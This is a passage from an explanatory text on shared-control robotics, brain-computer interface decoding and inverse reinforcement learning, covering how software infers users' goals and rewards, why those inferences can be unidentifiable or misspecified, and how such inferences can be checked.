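In shared control, also called shared autonomy, a machine infers a goal from a user's commands and helps the user reach it. *Human-Centered Shared Autonomy for Motor Planning, Learning, and Control Applications* (2025) lists input devices that people with severe motor impairments may use, including two-axis joysticks, switches operated by breath or head movements, eye trackers and brain-computer interfaces. Most of these devices give far fewer signals than a robot arm has joints. Researchers have used inverse reinforcement learning and Bayesian inference to guess which object a user is reaching for.

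Many systems predict the most likely goal and then blend the user's command with their own:

command = (1 − α) × user's command + α × machine's command

The machine's share, α, grows with its confidence in the prediction. *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization* (Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell, 2015) describes a system designed to help before the goal is clear. The system has a list of possible goals and assumes that the user follows a maximum-entropy policy for one of them, with a cost that depends on distance. It updates the probabilities of the goals after each joystick command. It then chooses its action by averaging over the goals, weighted by probability, and plans as if it will learn the true goal at the next step.

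Suppose one object lies 30 degrees to the left of straight ahead and another 30 degrees to the right. If both are equally probable, the sideways parts of the assistance cancel, and the arm moves forward at 87% of the speed it would have with a single goal straight ahead. A system that waits until it is confident would not move in this case. If the left object's probability rises to 90%, the assistance points 25 degrees to the left.

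Ten people with experience in robotics used this system and a blending system to pick up a canteen, a block and a cup. They were significantly faster with the new system and gave less input, probably in part because the blending system gave no help until the hand was near an object. Yet they tended to prefer the blending system, with an average rating of 2.9 on a scale from 1 (prefer blending) to 7 (prefer the new system), although this preference was not statistically significant. They felt less in control with the new system, and one disliked the feeling that it had a mind of its own.

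In *Autonomy Infused Teleoperation with Application to BCI Manipulation*, Muelling, Venkatraman and colleagues (2015) tested shared control with two people who had paralysis and electrodes in the brain. The participants' decoders produced four signals, three for the velocity of a robot's hand and one for opening and closing it. A camera located the objects, and the software looked up suitable grips in a library. To infer which object the user wanted, the software used the same calculation as for the taxi driver's destination, with straight-line distance as the penalty. It then blended the user's command with its own, giving its own more weight as the hand approached a grip.

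In one test, the two participants had two minutes to grasp a block or a ball and put it on a raised surface. With assistance, the first completed 13 of 15 trials and the second completed 8 of 15. Neither completed any without it. Nobody told them which mode was on. On a scale where 10 means extremely difficult, they rated the task 2.4 and 3.2 on average with assistance, and 8.8 and 7.8 with direct control.

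The improvement in this test came from help with the movement and the grip, not from guessing which object the user wanted, because only one object was on the table. The software shaped the hand in advance, ignored early commands to close it and kept squeezing until the user sent a strong signal to let go. These rules also contain assumptions about intention, because they treat an early command to close the hand as a decoding error or a mistake.

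A separate test, with the second participant only, required the system to guess which object the participant wanted. Two blocks stood 10 to 31 cm apart, and an experimenter told the participant which one to pick up. The participant grasped the right block in 32 of 36 attempts, taking 18 seconds on average. Only one of the four failures came from a wrong guess about the target. Picking a block at random would have been wrong about 18 times, so the participant's commands clearly informed the choice. Two well-separated blocks are an easy case, though, and wrong guesses would have been more likely on a cluttered table.

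### AI copilots

UCLA Samueli's *AI Co-Pilot Boosts Noninvasive Brain-Computer Interface by Interpreting User Intent* (2025) describes how Johannes Lee, Jonathan Kao and their colleagues at UCLA recorded brain activity with an EEG cap instead of implanted electrodes. Three of the four participants had no motor impairment, and the fourth was paralyzed from the waist down. A neural network extracted features from the EEG, a Kalman filter turned them into movements, and the decoder kept adapting during use. An AI "copilot" with a camera observed the decoded movements, inferred what the user wanted to do, and helped them do it.

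In one task, participants moved a cursor to eight targets and held it on each for half a second. The review *Non-Invasive Brain-Computer Interfaces* reports that the copilot raised the rate of reaching targets 2.1-fold in the participants without impairments and 3.9-fold in the paralyzed participant. In the other task, participants used a robot arm to move four blocks to new places. The paralyzed participant could not do this without the copilot, but with it he succeeded 93% of the time and took about six and a half minutes to move the four blocks.

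Eduardo Fernández, a bioengineer at Miguel Hernández University, explains in Science Media Centre Spain's *AI used to improve brain-computer interfaces for people with paralysis* (2025) that a copilot can help so much because someone's remaining movements are often fairly predictable once their goal is known. The hard part is identifying the goal. He also notes that the study had only one patient and that its tasks were not designed to resemble daily life. The review suggests testing copilots where the targets are unknown or the surroundings change.

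A copilot can speed up a cursor without the software reading the brain any better, because it adds information from the scene, much as a language model adds information about likely sentences. Li and colleagues designed their simulated grasping task to separate the two sources of information. They placed three cubes around a robot and recorded a demonstration of it grasping each cube in the same layout, so the scene alone didn't indicate which cube was intended. When they used a monkey's neural activity from a trial with the matching goal, the robot grasped the intended cube in 27 of 30 scenes. They then swapped in activity from a trial with a different goal. In 16 of the scenes, another cube lay in the new direction. The robot followed the new direction in 13 of those scenes and lifted nothing in the other three. A similar swap would show how much of a copilot's success depends on the user.

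### When the machine guesses wrong

If the machine guesses the wrong goal, it can leave the user unable to reach the right one. Suppose the user of a robot arm wants an object straight ahead, but the machine heads for another one 60 degrees to the left, and both can command the same top speed. If each has half the control and the user steers straight ahead, the arm moves 30 degrees off course. The user can correct this by steering 60 degrees to the right. But if the machine's share is above 54%, even a full command to the right can't cancel the drift to the left. Muelling and colleagues therefore set a minimum for the user's share. They adapted this minimum to each person and increased it when the user's command differed greatly from the machine's plan, so that the user could break away from that plan.

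Some systems can also reinforce their own wrong guesses, because the assistance moves the arm and the system then treats that movement as evidence about the goal. Javdani and colleagues avoid this by updating the probabilities only from the user's commands. Muelling and colleagues instead use the hand's starting point and current position, so their calculation also counts any movement the machine added. This did little harm in their test, where the system guessed wrong in only one of 36 attempts. It could matter more when the user's commands are weak, since most of the movement would then come from the machine. A cursor decoder that retrains on its own output has a similar weakness.

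The user also has to notice when the robot has inferred the wrong goal. *Legible Shared Autonomy* (2026) points out that when two objects lie in nearly the same direction, the robot's first movements look the same whichever one it has inferred, so the user discovers a wrong guess only after the paths separate. Users can waste effort even when the guess is correct, because they keep steering if they can't tell that the robot has inferred their goal. The paper proposes that the robot move in a way that makes its inferred goal obvious early on.

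*What Is My Robot Thinking?* (Belsare, Karimi and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of showing or telling people the goal a robot had inferred. Twenty-five people steered a robot arm with a game controller to put groceries on shelves and sort recycling. When they could see or hear which object the robot had inferred as the goal, the robot's goal matched theirs better and they made fewer corrections. The inference and the assistance were the same in every shared-control condition, so the improvement came from the feedback.

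Adding the robot's confidence in every possible object to the display did not consistently help. In the shelf task, 52% of participants liked this display best. In the recycling task, where six objects cluttered the table, only 16% did, and 48% preferred a single box around the inferred object. These tests did not include BCI users, whose commands are noisier and who may find it harder to correct the robot quickly.

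Even a correct guess about the goal can lead to unwanted help. In Javdani and colleagues' study, some users who preferred blending often steered against the assistance. The researchers calculated what the system would have done for one of these users if it had known the true goal, and the user's commands would still have opposed it at times. Even with the right object, the assistance did not match how this person wanted to reach it. The system inferred the goal using a distance-based cost function that the researchers had chosen in advance, and the user's resistance did not change that function.

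Other users let the robot do most of the moving and steered only to correct it. One user gave no command along one axis in any of three trials with the system, because the assistance was already moving the robot along that axis toward all the objects. This was a sensible way to use the system, but it violated the human model's assumption that people steer as if nobody were helping them.

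## What behavior cannot reveal about rewards

Some users in Javdani and colleagues' study let the robot do most of the moving. More data would not correct the inference about these users, because the model of human behavior was wrong, a problem called misspecification. Inference can also fail with a correct model if several reward functions explain the same behavior equally well, a problem of identifiability. Skalse and Abate (2024) analyze both problems in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They focus mainly on finding out what a person wants, since imitation does not require the true rewards.

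### Three explanations of one choice

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person as a combination of a reward function R and a planner p. The planner is a rule that turns a reward function into a policy π, so it contains all the person's rationality, habits and biases:

p(R) = π

Watching someone can reveal at most their policy, which is what they would do in every situation. Suppose a person always picks tea over coffee. At least three combinations explain this:

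| Planner | Reward for tea | Reward for coffee | The person picks | An assistant that maximizes this reward serves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picks the highest reward | 1 | 0 | Tea | Tea |
| Picks the lowest reward | −1 | 0 | Tea | Coffee |
| Picks tea whatever the rewards are | 0 | 0 | Tea | Either |

Every reward function fits the observed choices, because one can combine it with a planner that picks tea whatever the rewards are. In the noisy-choice model, a person who tends to pick the option with the lowest reward has a negative β. If β is −1, someone who picks tea 80% of the time gets 1.39 less reward from tea than from coffee.

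Watching the person in more situations doesn't show whether they are maximizing R or minimizing −R, because both lead to the same choices everywhere. The self-calibrating cursor had a similar tie between opposite corners of the grid, but there an action with the same label under both goals could break it.

An assistant that knows nothing about the planner also can't rule out a large loss by being cautious. If rewards lie between −1 and 1, serving tea could lose the person as much as 2, since tea might be worth −1 and coffee 1. Choosing by coin toss reduces the worst expected loss to 1, and no other strategy does better. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a general theorem that, whatever policy a machine follows, some reward function makes its loss at least half of the largest possible loss.

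### Why simplicity does not pick the right explanation

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest of several explanations that fit the data, as scientists often do, would favor the wrong pairs of planner and reward function. They measure a pair's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it.

A planner and a reward function fit a person's behavior if running the planner on the reward function produces the person's policy. A program for any such pair therefore becomes a program for the policy with a few extra lines. A few more lines turn the policy back into a pair, such as a reward of zero for everything and a planner that ignores rewards and follows the policy. Another such pair gives a reward of 1 to whatever the person does and 0 to everything else, with a planner that picks the highest immediate reward. If the shortest pair that fits takes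 a million bits and each conversion adds 100, each of these uninformative pairs takes at most 1,000,200 bits.

The pair that people would consider right is probably longer, because it has to specify which of a person's actions are mistakes and how large those mistakes are. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for various goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A policy only has to include what people pay, but the right pair also has to include how much of the price is a mistake. People from different cultures, or even one person on different occasions, may judge that differently. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that this part of the argument is a conjecture.

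Simplicity also fails to separate a sensible pair of planner and reward function from its opposite, since two minus signs turn a planner that pursues R into one that avoids −R. If each extra bit halves a pair's prior probability and the minus signs take ten bits, the original pair is about 1,000 times as probable. But program lengths depend on the programming language, and a language built around costs instead of rewards could reverse this advantage. One could even design a language in which the right pair has the shortest program, but this would require already knowing the right pair.

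Simplicity can still help predict what people will do, but it doesn't help separate their wishes from their mistakes, because every way of dividing the behavior between the two makes the same predictions.

### Normative assumptions

To choose among the pairs, researchers have to add what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions. These concern which rewards are likely or what counts as roughly rational behavior, and observation alone cannot supply them. Two examples are that β is positive and that people who miss a deadline usually didn't want to miss it. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share some normative assumptions, because they often agree about what someone else wants.

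The same action can fit exactly opposite rewards, depending on what the person believes. Suppose Alice is playing poker against Bob, and her full house beats anything he could hold except a pair of tens. Bob has been playing with great confidence, and Alice calls. She may want to win money and believe, from the odds of the cards, that Bob probably doesn't have the tens. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and believe, from his confidence, that he does have them.

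Someone who could read Alice's decision procedure might see whether it relied on the cards or on Bob's manner, but only if they knew what its variables stood for. In a person, those variables would be patterns of brain activity, and we would again need labels to interpret them.

Normative assumptions also determine what counts as manipulation. If someone buys a product after seeing a manipulative advertisement, they may have wanted it, or the advertisement may have overridden their judgment without changing what they wanted. Software designed to treat the purchase as evidence that they wanted the product has an incentive to show more such advertisements.

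### Comparing behavior in different circumstances

If researchers do know the planner, they can learn much more by watching people in different circumstances. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, assume that people look ahead and choose noisily, with a known noise level λ (equivalent to 1/β). They also assume a known discount factor γ, the share of its value that a reward keeps with each step of delay. In a single environment, the reward functions that produce a policy π are

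r(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) v(s′)

where v(s) is the value the person expects from state s onward. Any choice of v gives a reward function that fits. With 100 states and 4 actions, there are 400 unknown rewards. The policy provides only 300 independent numbers, because the probabilities in each state add up to 1, and the values v make up the missing 100.

Behavior in one environment doesn't separate what people enjoy now from what they expect later. Suppose a student studies on 80% of the evenings before exams and watches a film on the rest. With β = 1, studying must be worth 1.39 more than the film overall. The student may simply enjoy studying that much more and not care about the exam. Or the student may enjoy studying 3.11 less than the film, but expect it to improve the exam result by an amount worth 5. If γ is 0.9 per day, that improvement is worth 4.5 the evening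 before, so studying is still worth 4.5 − 3.11 = 1.39 more overall.

These explanations predict different behavior a week before the exam, assuming an evening's study helps just as much then. A student who enjoys studying will still do it 80% of the time. A student who studies because of the exam will do it only 33% of the time, because the improvement is then worth 5 × 0.9⁷ = 2.39, which is less than the effort of studying.

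Cao and colleagues prove that rewards can be determined, up to a constant added to all of them, by watching people with the same rewards act under two different discount factors or in two sufficiently different environments. A single task can also be enough if it ends at a known time and meets some further conditions, because behavior changes as the end approaches.

Small errors in the data matter more when the environments are similar. If researchers compare the student's behavior one day and seven days before the exam, an error of 0.1 in the log-odds changes the estimated value of the exam improvement by about 0.24. If they compare one day with two days, the same error changes it by 1.1.

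None of this contradicts Armstrong and Mindermann. A second student, whose rewards all had the opposite sign and who minimized reward, would make the same choices as the first on every day. Cao and colleagues rule out that explanation by assuming how the student turns rewards into choices.

They also assume exponential discounting, in which each step of delay reduces a reward by the same proportion. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) points out that all the earlier identifiability papers it reviews make this assumption. People often don't discount this way. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) note that people typically prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but that once the 30 days have passed, some would take the $100 immediately rather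 than wait another day for $110.

Some of the remaining ambiguity is harmless, because different reward functions can lead to the same decision. On the evening before the exam, both explanations of the student's behavior favor studying. But if there were a 50% chance that the exam would be canceled, the improvement would be worth 2.25 on average, and only a student who enjoys studying should study. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) prove more generally that even if the human model is correct, data from one environment cannot guarantee the right decisions once the discount factor or the consequences of actions change.

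### Harmless and harmful errors in the human model

The same 2022 paper analyzes which errors in the human model would still lead to acceptable rewards, given unlimited data. Its stricter criterion requires the inferred rewards to rank all policies in the same order as the true rewards, while its more lenient one requires only that the best policies be the same under both. Besides perfect choice and the Boltzmann model, the paper covers maximum causal entropy, in which people maximize reward plus a bonus for varied actions.

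| Assumed human model | Errors that preserve the whole ranking | Errors that preserve the best policies |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect choice | None, since even correct data leave the ranking open | None |
| Boltzmann | A wrong β | Any error, if the best action is still the most common in every situation |
| Maximum causal entropy | A wrong weight on varied actions | No simple rule |

Suppose a person likes tea best, then coffee, then water. They pick tea 60% of the time, water 30% and coffee 10%, because water is usually within reach. The Boltzmann model correctly infers that tea is best but ranks water above coffee, so an assistant that uses it will bring the wrong drink when the tea runs out. A wrong β would not cause this mistake, as long as the person's true β is the same in every situation.

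None of these models is robust to a wrong discount factor or wrong assumptions about what actions lead to, even under the lenient criterion. Suppose researchers assume that the student who studies because of the exam has a discount factor of 0.95 instead of 0.9. They can still fit the behavior on both days exactly, with a penalty of 6.57 for studying and a reward of 8.38 for the improvement. But if there is a 25% chance that the exam will be canceled, the fitted rewards make the improvement worth only 5.97 on average after discounting, so the film seems better. With the student's true rewards and discount factor, the improvement is worth 3.38 and the penalty for studying is 3.11, so the student should study.

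In the proof, any change in the best policies counts as a failure, even if the person would lose little by it. Skalse and Abate expect a nearly correct discount factor to give nearly correct rankings, and in their 2024 article they also study how far apart the true and inferred rewards can be. They cite earlier work showing that mistakes about which options a person had can be catastrophic in some cases. Assuming that the laptop's owner knew where to find the robot's off switch would be such a mistake.

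### Small errors with large effects

*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) compares how large the error in the human model is with how large the resulting error in the reward is. It measures the model's error by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the person's real action probabilities and the model's, which is zero when the two match.

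Their pessimistic theorem applies to continuous actions, such as how far to push a joystick. For any set of demonstrations, it is possible to construct a hypothetical person who differs arbitrarily little from the human model but whose true rewards are far from the inferred ones. The demonstrated actions are also the ones this person is most likely to take.

A case based on their example shows how this is possible. A person picks a number between 0 and 1, and θ describes which end they prefer. They pick 0.9, so we infer from the noisy-choice model that θ is close to 1. But suppose that people with θ close to 0 are a billion times as likely as the model predicts to pick a number in an interval around 0.9 that is only a trillionth wide. They would still pick a number in that interval less than once in a thousand choices, so the model describes them almost perfectly. Yet a choice of 0.9 is now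 far better evidence for a θ close to 0 than for one close to 1.

Hong and colleagues consider this unlikely in practice, because the quirk has to coincide exactly with the observed actions. They then prove a more optimistic result for human models that respond smoothly to rewards. As the reward parameters change, the logarithm of each action's probability has to follow a curve that bends downward everywhere by at least a certain amount, c. If both the person and the model meet this condition, and the data determine a unique reward, then

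average ‖θ̂ − θ*‖² ≤ (2/c) × average KL divergence

where θ* is the true reward parameter and θ̂ the inferred one. Halving the model's error therefore halves the bound on the squared error in the reward. The quirk breaks the condition because the probability of picking 0.9 jumps when θ gets close to 0. More natural behavior can break it too, and the paper includes a simple navigation problem in which it does.

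For a wrong discount factor, Hong and colleagues show that the KL divergence is at most

2 |A| R_max |γ̂ − γ*| / ((1 − γ̂)(1 − γ*))

where |A| is the number of actions, R_max the largest possible reward, and γ̂ and γ* the assumed and true discount factors. With two actions, rewards of up to 1, and a discount factor of 0.95 instead of 0.9, the bound is 40. That is too large to be useful, since a divergence of 40 would mean that the model considered the person's usual actions practically impossible. The formula guarantees that the error disappears as the assumed discount factor approaches the true one, but not that an ordinary mistake does little harm. It is also compatible with Skalse and Abate's negative result, because rewards that are nearly right can still reverse a close decision.

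In simulations, small errors in the model of human behavior produced small errors in the inferred reward. Hong and colleagues tested simulated demonstrators who were shortsighted, overestimated their control over events or were still learning a task. They also recorded 10 people playing a spacecraft-landing game, and treated the landing pad's position as the unknown reward. These players didn't allow enough for gravity and often crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers trained a network to imitate the players, then built human models by combining it in various proportions with a near-perfect player. The larger the network's share of the model, the more accurately they inferred the pad's position.

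This is encouraging, but every step in the test moved the model directly toward the behavior it was meant to explain, and only one number was unknown. Researchers trying to improve a model of real people don't know in advance which changes will bring it closer to how people behave.

### Mistaken beliefs about how the world responds

The players who misjudged gravity may have been making sensible choices based on false beliefs, like the monkeys whose internal model didn't match the cursor. Suppose that each press of a button moves a robot 1 cm, but a user believes each press moves it 2 cm. The user presses three times to move the robot 6 cm. Software that assumes the user's belief is correct will infer a target 3 cm away, because someone who knew the true distance per press and wanted to move the robot 3 cm would also press three times. But if researchers once tell the user to move the robot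 6 cm, they can work out the user's belief, then use it to infer targets they don't know.

*Where Do You Think You're Going?* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2018) extended this idea to tasks with many steps. Its software looks for the beliefs that make a user's actions most probable on tasks with known rewards. One task may not be enough, because a belief that every action leads straight to that task's goal could explain everything the user does. Using several tasks prevents this. It also helps to assume that users expect only results that some available action could produce.

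Twelve people played the landing game with nine possible landing sites. The fitted beliefs matched a slower game than the real one. The software then used these beliefs to help the players, without knowing which site they were aiming for. After each command, it calculated what the player expected to happen and chose the action that would come closest to that in the real game. With this help, players landed successfully significantly more often and crashed less. On a scale from 1 to 7, their agreement that the game had carried out their intended actions rose from 2.75 to 5.25.

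The better landings are only indirect evidence for the fitted beliefs. The assistance also reduced the spacecraft's average speed by 30%, which could have made the game easier whatever the players believed.

Reddy and colleagues also tried to infer rewards and beliefs at the same time in a simulated grid, without using any tasks whose rewards were known. This worked better than chance but much worse than learning the beliefs first, as Armstrong and Mindermann's result would suggest.

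### Learning the bias from data

False beliefs are only one possible reason for poor decisions. Shah and colleagues describe a graduate student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks and misses the deadline. Software that attributes the missed deadline to a preference for short-term rewards might infer that the student enjoys writing late into the night. Shah and colleagues trained a neural network to act as the planner and learn the bias from data, instead of choosing a bias in advance.

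They simulated 12 kinds of people who moved around grids in which seven squares had rewards. Some planned perfectly, while others were shortsighted, overconfident, underconfident, or tempted by nearby rewards. Half of the 12 kinds also chose their moves with some randomness. In one version of the method, the network first learned the planner from grids with known rewards. In another, it started as a near-perfect planner, then adjusted its planning and the inferred rewards together. To evaluate the inferred rewards, the researchers calculated how much true reward someone would earn by acting on them perfectly.

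| Method | Average share of the possible reward |
|---|---|
| Assume perfect planning | 67% |
| Assume noisy choice | 80% |
| Learn the planner from known rewards | 90% |
| Learn planner and rewards together, from a near-perfect start | 86% |
| Learn planner and rewards together, without that start | 3% |

The last version failed even though it predicted behavior well. For people who planned perfectly, it predicted 72% of their moves in grids with new walls, compared with 64% for the version that started from a near-perfect planner. So accurate predictions are not evidence of correct rewards if the software has also learned the planner. Starting from a near-perfect planner made the difference because it supplied the normative assumption that people are reasonably good at getting what they want.

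Learning the planner introduces error because the network only approximates planning. When the simulated person planned perfectly, the inferred rewards yielded 98% of the maximum with an exact calculation in place of the network, and about 87% with the learned planners. Shah and colleagues conclude that this loss outweighs the benefit of learning the bias, but their full results show that this depends on the person. For someone who chose noisily but had no other bias, the exact planner yielded only 9%, while both learned planners yielded 91%. A better network than those of 2019 would reduce the approximation error, but the method would still need known rewards or an assumption about how well people plan.

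This study used only simulated people, and each had the same bias in every grid. Shah and colleagues point out that real people probably have different biases in different tasks, which would make it harder to transfer a bias learned in one task to another.

### When irrational behavior reveals more

A known bias can make rewards easier to infer. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, describe a driver behind slower traffic. A driver who plans well takes the same route however much they care about speed, so an observer cannot infer that preference from the route. A shortsighted driver who cares a lot about speed starts to overtake on the wrong side, while one who cares less merges and stays in lane. Software that correctly models the driver as shortsighted can therefore infer the preference from the maneuver.

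Noise in a person's choices can help in the same way. If β is known, how often they choose the worse drink shows how strongly they prefer the better one.

Chan and colleagues simulated eight types of irrationality in small random environments with 64 possible reward functions. They gave the software the correct model of the simulated human and measured how much probability it assigned to the true reward function. With 30 observed actions, every type except a distorted perception of gains and losses had at least one setting that was more informative than perfect rationality. Many other settings made inference worse.

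The benefit also depends on knowing the bias. When the software treated a systematically biased person as making only random errors, it sometimes did worse than if it had ignored the behavior. With 64 equally likely reward functions, ignoring the behavior leaves the true one with a probability of 1.6%, and a wrong model of the person can push it far below that. Knowing the type of bias but not its exact strength was still better than assuming random errors. This may be the most useful result in practice, because psychologists can often identify a bias without being able to measure it precisely in one person.

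Chan and colleagues simulated people because measuring the accuracy of an inference requires knowing the person's true rewards. Researchers could ask real people what they want, but they would have to make assumptions about how the answers are biased. The landing-game studies with 10 and 12 people avoided this problem by giving players a goal. The studies therefore tested whether software could cope with real mistakes, but not whether it could discover a preference that nobody had assigned.

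## Comparing the assumptions and checking the result

Like the landing-game researchers, BCI researchers usually know what participants intend because they assign the target. When people pursue their own goals, both kinds of inference depend on a model of the user that nobody can check against known goals. The two differ in how much harm a wrong model does and how soon someone notices.

| | BCI decoding | Reward inference |
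|---|---|---|
| What researchers infer | Usually a command, such as a velocity; sometimes a goal, such as a key or a word | Usually a preference, written as a reward function; in shared control, a goal |
| Number of possible goals | Often small: 8 targets, 36 keys or the 400 squares of PRI-T's grid. Free text allows far more | Unlimited, unless researchers restrict rewards to a few features |
| Human model | The user aims at the target, and firing rates vary with the aim | The person usually picks the option with the higher reward, with a reliability of β |
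| Errors that leave no trace | A constant gain or rotation between the real aim and the assumed one | The scale of the rewards, and swaps between planner and reward |
| When the user sees an error | Within a fraction of a second for a cursor, or seconds for a sentence | When a machine acts on the reward, which may be much later |
| Whether the user can correct it | Usually, by steering back or deleting a word | Only if they notice it and the software learns from their objection |

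### Errors that cancel and errors that don't

The untraceable errors have the same cause. Recordings can't separate a user's neural code from a constant error in the labels, and behavior can't separate a planner from a reward, so a mistake about one can hide a mistake about the other.

The harm from a wrong assumption depends on how researchers use the result. A decoder reverses the neural code and the mistaken aim together, so the two errors cancel, and the user who aimed 30 degrees to the left still reached the target. In reward inference, researchers separate the reward from the planner and use it in a machine that plans differently. For example, if software models the tea drinker as someone who picks the lowest reward, it predicts tea correctly, but a machine that maximizes the inferred reward will serve coffee.

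In this respect, a decoder is closer to imitation than to reward inference. It would lose its protection if researchers used only one part of the combination. For example, if they used the fitted encoding model to estimate the preferred direction of each of that user's neurons, every estimate would be 30 degrees off, even though the cursor works.

Errors of scale can also do more harm in rewards than in cursor control, where a user who finds the cursor too fast can try a slower setting. If one person's inferred reward is twice as large as it should be, it still ranks that person's options correctly, but an assistant that serves two people would give that person's wishes too much weight whenever the two disagree.

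### How far success with BCIs carries over

BCI research gives some reasons for optimism about inferring preferences. Crude human models have often been good enough. Labels based on position error ignore the way people brake, yet they produced essentially the same decoders as more realistic labels. Target inference can also recover from its mistakes while the user keeps steering toward the real target. An assistant that acts in small, reversible steps would give people a similar chance to correct it. If it brings the tea drinker coffee, they can send it back, and if this happens on several mornings, that would be strong evidence that the assistant has inferred the wrong reward.

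BCIs also benefit from information outside the brain, such as the layout of a screen or the usual order of words. Knowledge of what most people want could help reward inference in the same way. It would also bias the inference toward common preferences over unusual ones, as a language model favors "tea" over "Tia".

The comparison is weaker when people can't see a mistake or can't undo it. A cursor user knows the target and sees an error about a tenth of a second after it happens. But if software infers someone's risk tolerance from their purchases and invests their pension accordingly, they may not discover a mistake until decades later, when they can no longer make up the loss.

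People adapt to both kinds of system. Someone who learns to compensate for a rotated cursor still wants to reach the same target, but someone who lives with an assistant's wrong guess for years may come to want what the assistant provides. Their behavior would then seem to confirm the guess.

Optimizing a policy against an inferred reward shifts it toward whatever scores highest, including outcomes that score high only because the reward is wrong. Cursor decoders mostly don't have this problem because they turn whatever activity the user produces into a movement.

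The BCI results are therefore good evidence that software can infer which of a few goals a user has when feedback is quick and the user can undo mistakes, but weak evidence about preferences, because the researchers assigned the participants' goals in nearly all the experiments.

### Task success and cued tests

The simplest check is whether the user succeeds at the task. If people regularly reach targets they chose themselves, the device is useful to them. But success doesn't show that the labels matched their intentions, because a decoder can compensate for a constant error. Success may also come from an AI copilot instead of the decoder.

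Success at a task also tests only the abilities that the task requires. Merel and colleagues used a simulated monkey arm that had to touch a wand with two fingers. Because they had created the simulated neurons, they could compare the estimated neural code with the true one. The estimate improved quickly for the shoulder, which most reaches used, but much more slowly for the small joint near a fingertip. A user could therefore succeed at this task with a decoder that would fail at tasks requiring fine finger control, such as buttoning a shirt.

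Researchers can also train a decoder on everyday use and test it on a task with known targets. Wilson and colleagues did this for T11, using cued tasks from the start or end of the same day. This avoids scoring the decoder against labels derived from its own output. But it assumes that T11 aimed straight at the cued targets and that his neural activity was similar in both settings. For speech, cued tests overestimated T15's everyday accuracy.

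A cued test can also show how much the user is compensating for a bad decoder. During T5's month with PRI-T, each day began with an open-loop block, in which he did not control the cursor and so could not correct its errors. In the second week, the correlation between the decoder's output and the target direction was 0.14 (81%) higher on average with PRI-T than with factor analysis stabilization. So T5's faster control with PRI-T did not come only from his own corrections.

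### Why the best predictions may not give the best control

Researchers often compare decoders offline by how well each predicts the assumed intention in recordings left out of the fitting. This can expose a decoder that has memorized its training data, but not a mistake that the training and test labels share. Even with perfect labels, the decoder that predicts best offline may not be the best one to use.

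Willett and colleagues describe an earlier study that varied the length of the time bins in a Kalman filter. The best offline predictions came from 150-millisecond bins, but 20-millisecond bins gave the best control. Longer bins average out more noise but probably also delay the user's corrections. A cursor moving at 6 cm per second travels 0.9 cm in 150 milliseconds and 0.12 cm in 20. In other studies that Willett and colleagues cite, decoders with worse offline predictions sometimes gave better control because users learned to compensate for consistent errors.

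An offline score leaves out this exchange between user and decoder. In a recording, the user's next command is fixed, whatever a new decoder would have done. The score also doesn't measure how precisely the user has to stop, although a small target requires a slower cursor than a large one. These omissions help explain why standard calibration didn't find the best gain and smoothing in Willett and colleagues' simulation.

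They solved this by simulating the whole loop with their piecewise-linear model, which is how they predicted performance in the 134 blocks described earlier. For each of 15 sessions, they fitted the model to one block, then simulated 1,000 movements under the gain and smoothing of each of the other blocks. They assumed that users would quickly adjust their braking to suit each setting. The predictions accounted for most of the variation in performance.

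The simulator also worked for targets it had not been fitted to. In nine other sessions, the researchers fitted it to about four minutes of movements to small, distant targets, then predicted performance for targets of other sizes and distances.

These results show that a model of the loop can predict control. They are less direct evidence that choosing a decoder by its offline score leads to the wrong choice, because the 134 blocks varied only gain and smoothing and did not compare the best offline decoder with the best online one. The evidence for that claim comes mainly from the earlier studies and the simulated user.

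The best setting also depends on what the user values. In a simulation based on T8's data, a keyboard was fastest overall when the cursor had to stay on a key for one second, with 93% of selections correct. Getting more than 99% right took 1.6 seconds per key. A user might prefer the faster setting for chatting with a friend and the more accurate one for entering a bank transfer, but the cursor data doesn't show which of these they are doing.

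### Reports, perturbations and questions

A user's own report can expose a mistake that no analysis of the recordings would find. For example, T5 asked when to start, which revealed that a minute of labels was wrong. But people can report only what they notice and can put into words, so they can't report the velocity they intended every 20 milliseconds. If someone communicates only through the decoder, their report also passes through the system being tested. In that case, an eye movement or another signal that doesn't pass through the decoder would be better evidence.

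Reports about preferences have other weaknesses. People may not foresee how much they will like an outcome, or give the answer they think others expect. Using their answers as evidence therefore also requires a model of how people answer questions.

Researchers can also change the device on purpose and see how the user responds. Suppose two keys lie in the same direction from the cursor, one 5 cm away and the other 10 cm. A movement toward them fits both equally well. If the software shifts the cursor 5 cm sideways, a user who wants the nearer key has to turn by 45 degrees, and one who wants the farther key by only 27. The size of the turn can therefore show which key the user wants. It can't reveal a constant rotation built into the decoder, because the readings before and after the shift would contain the same error.

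Larger or longer changes may also alter the user. In *Internal models for interpreting neural population activity during sensorimotor control*, the researchers perturbed the mapping, and the monkeys' internal models changed to match the new one. A test that lasts long enough for this to happen no longer measures the user's original aim. An equivalent test for preferences would change the circumstances of a choice, such as its price or timing, but it should not put a person's savings at risk.

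When the software is unsure what the user intends, it can ask. The probabilities that Wilson and colleagues used to weight their training labels could also determine when to ask. If a question takes the user two seconds and undoing a wrong action takes ten, asking saves time when the chance of a mistake is above 20%. The software should therefore act at 87% confidence but ask at 70%.

This rule fails when the software is confidently wrong. In the earlier drifting-decoder example, the software gave the wrong target a probability of 98%, so it would never have asked the user. Asking a few questions at random moments would help catch such errors. If the user rejects 10 of 50 guesses that each had a probability of 98%, something is wrong with the human model, since one rejection would be typical.

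### Measuring the error in a reward

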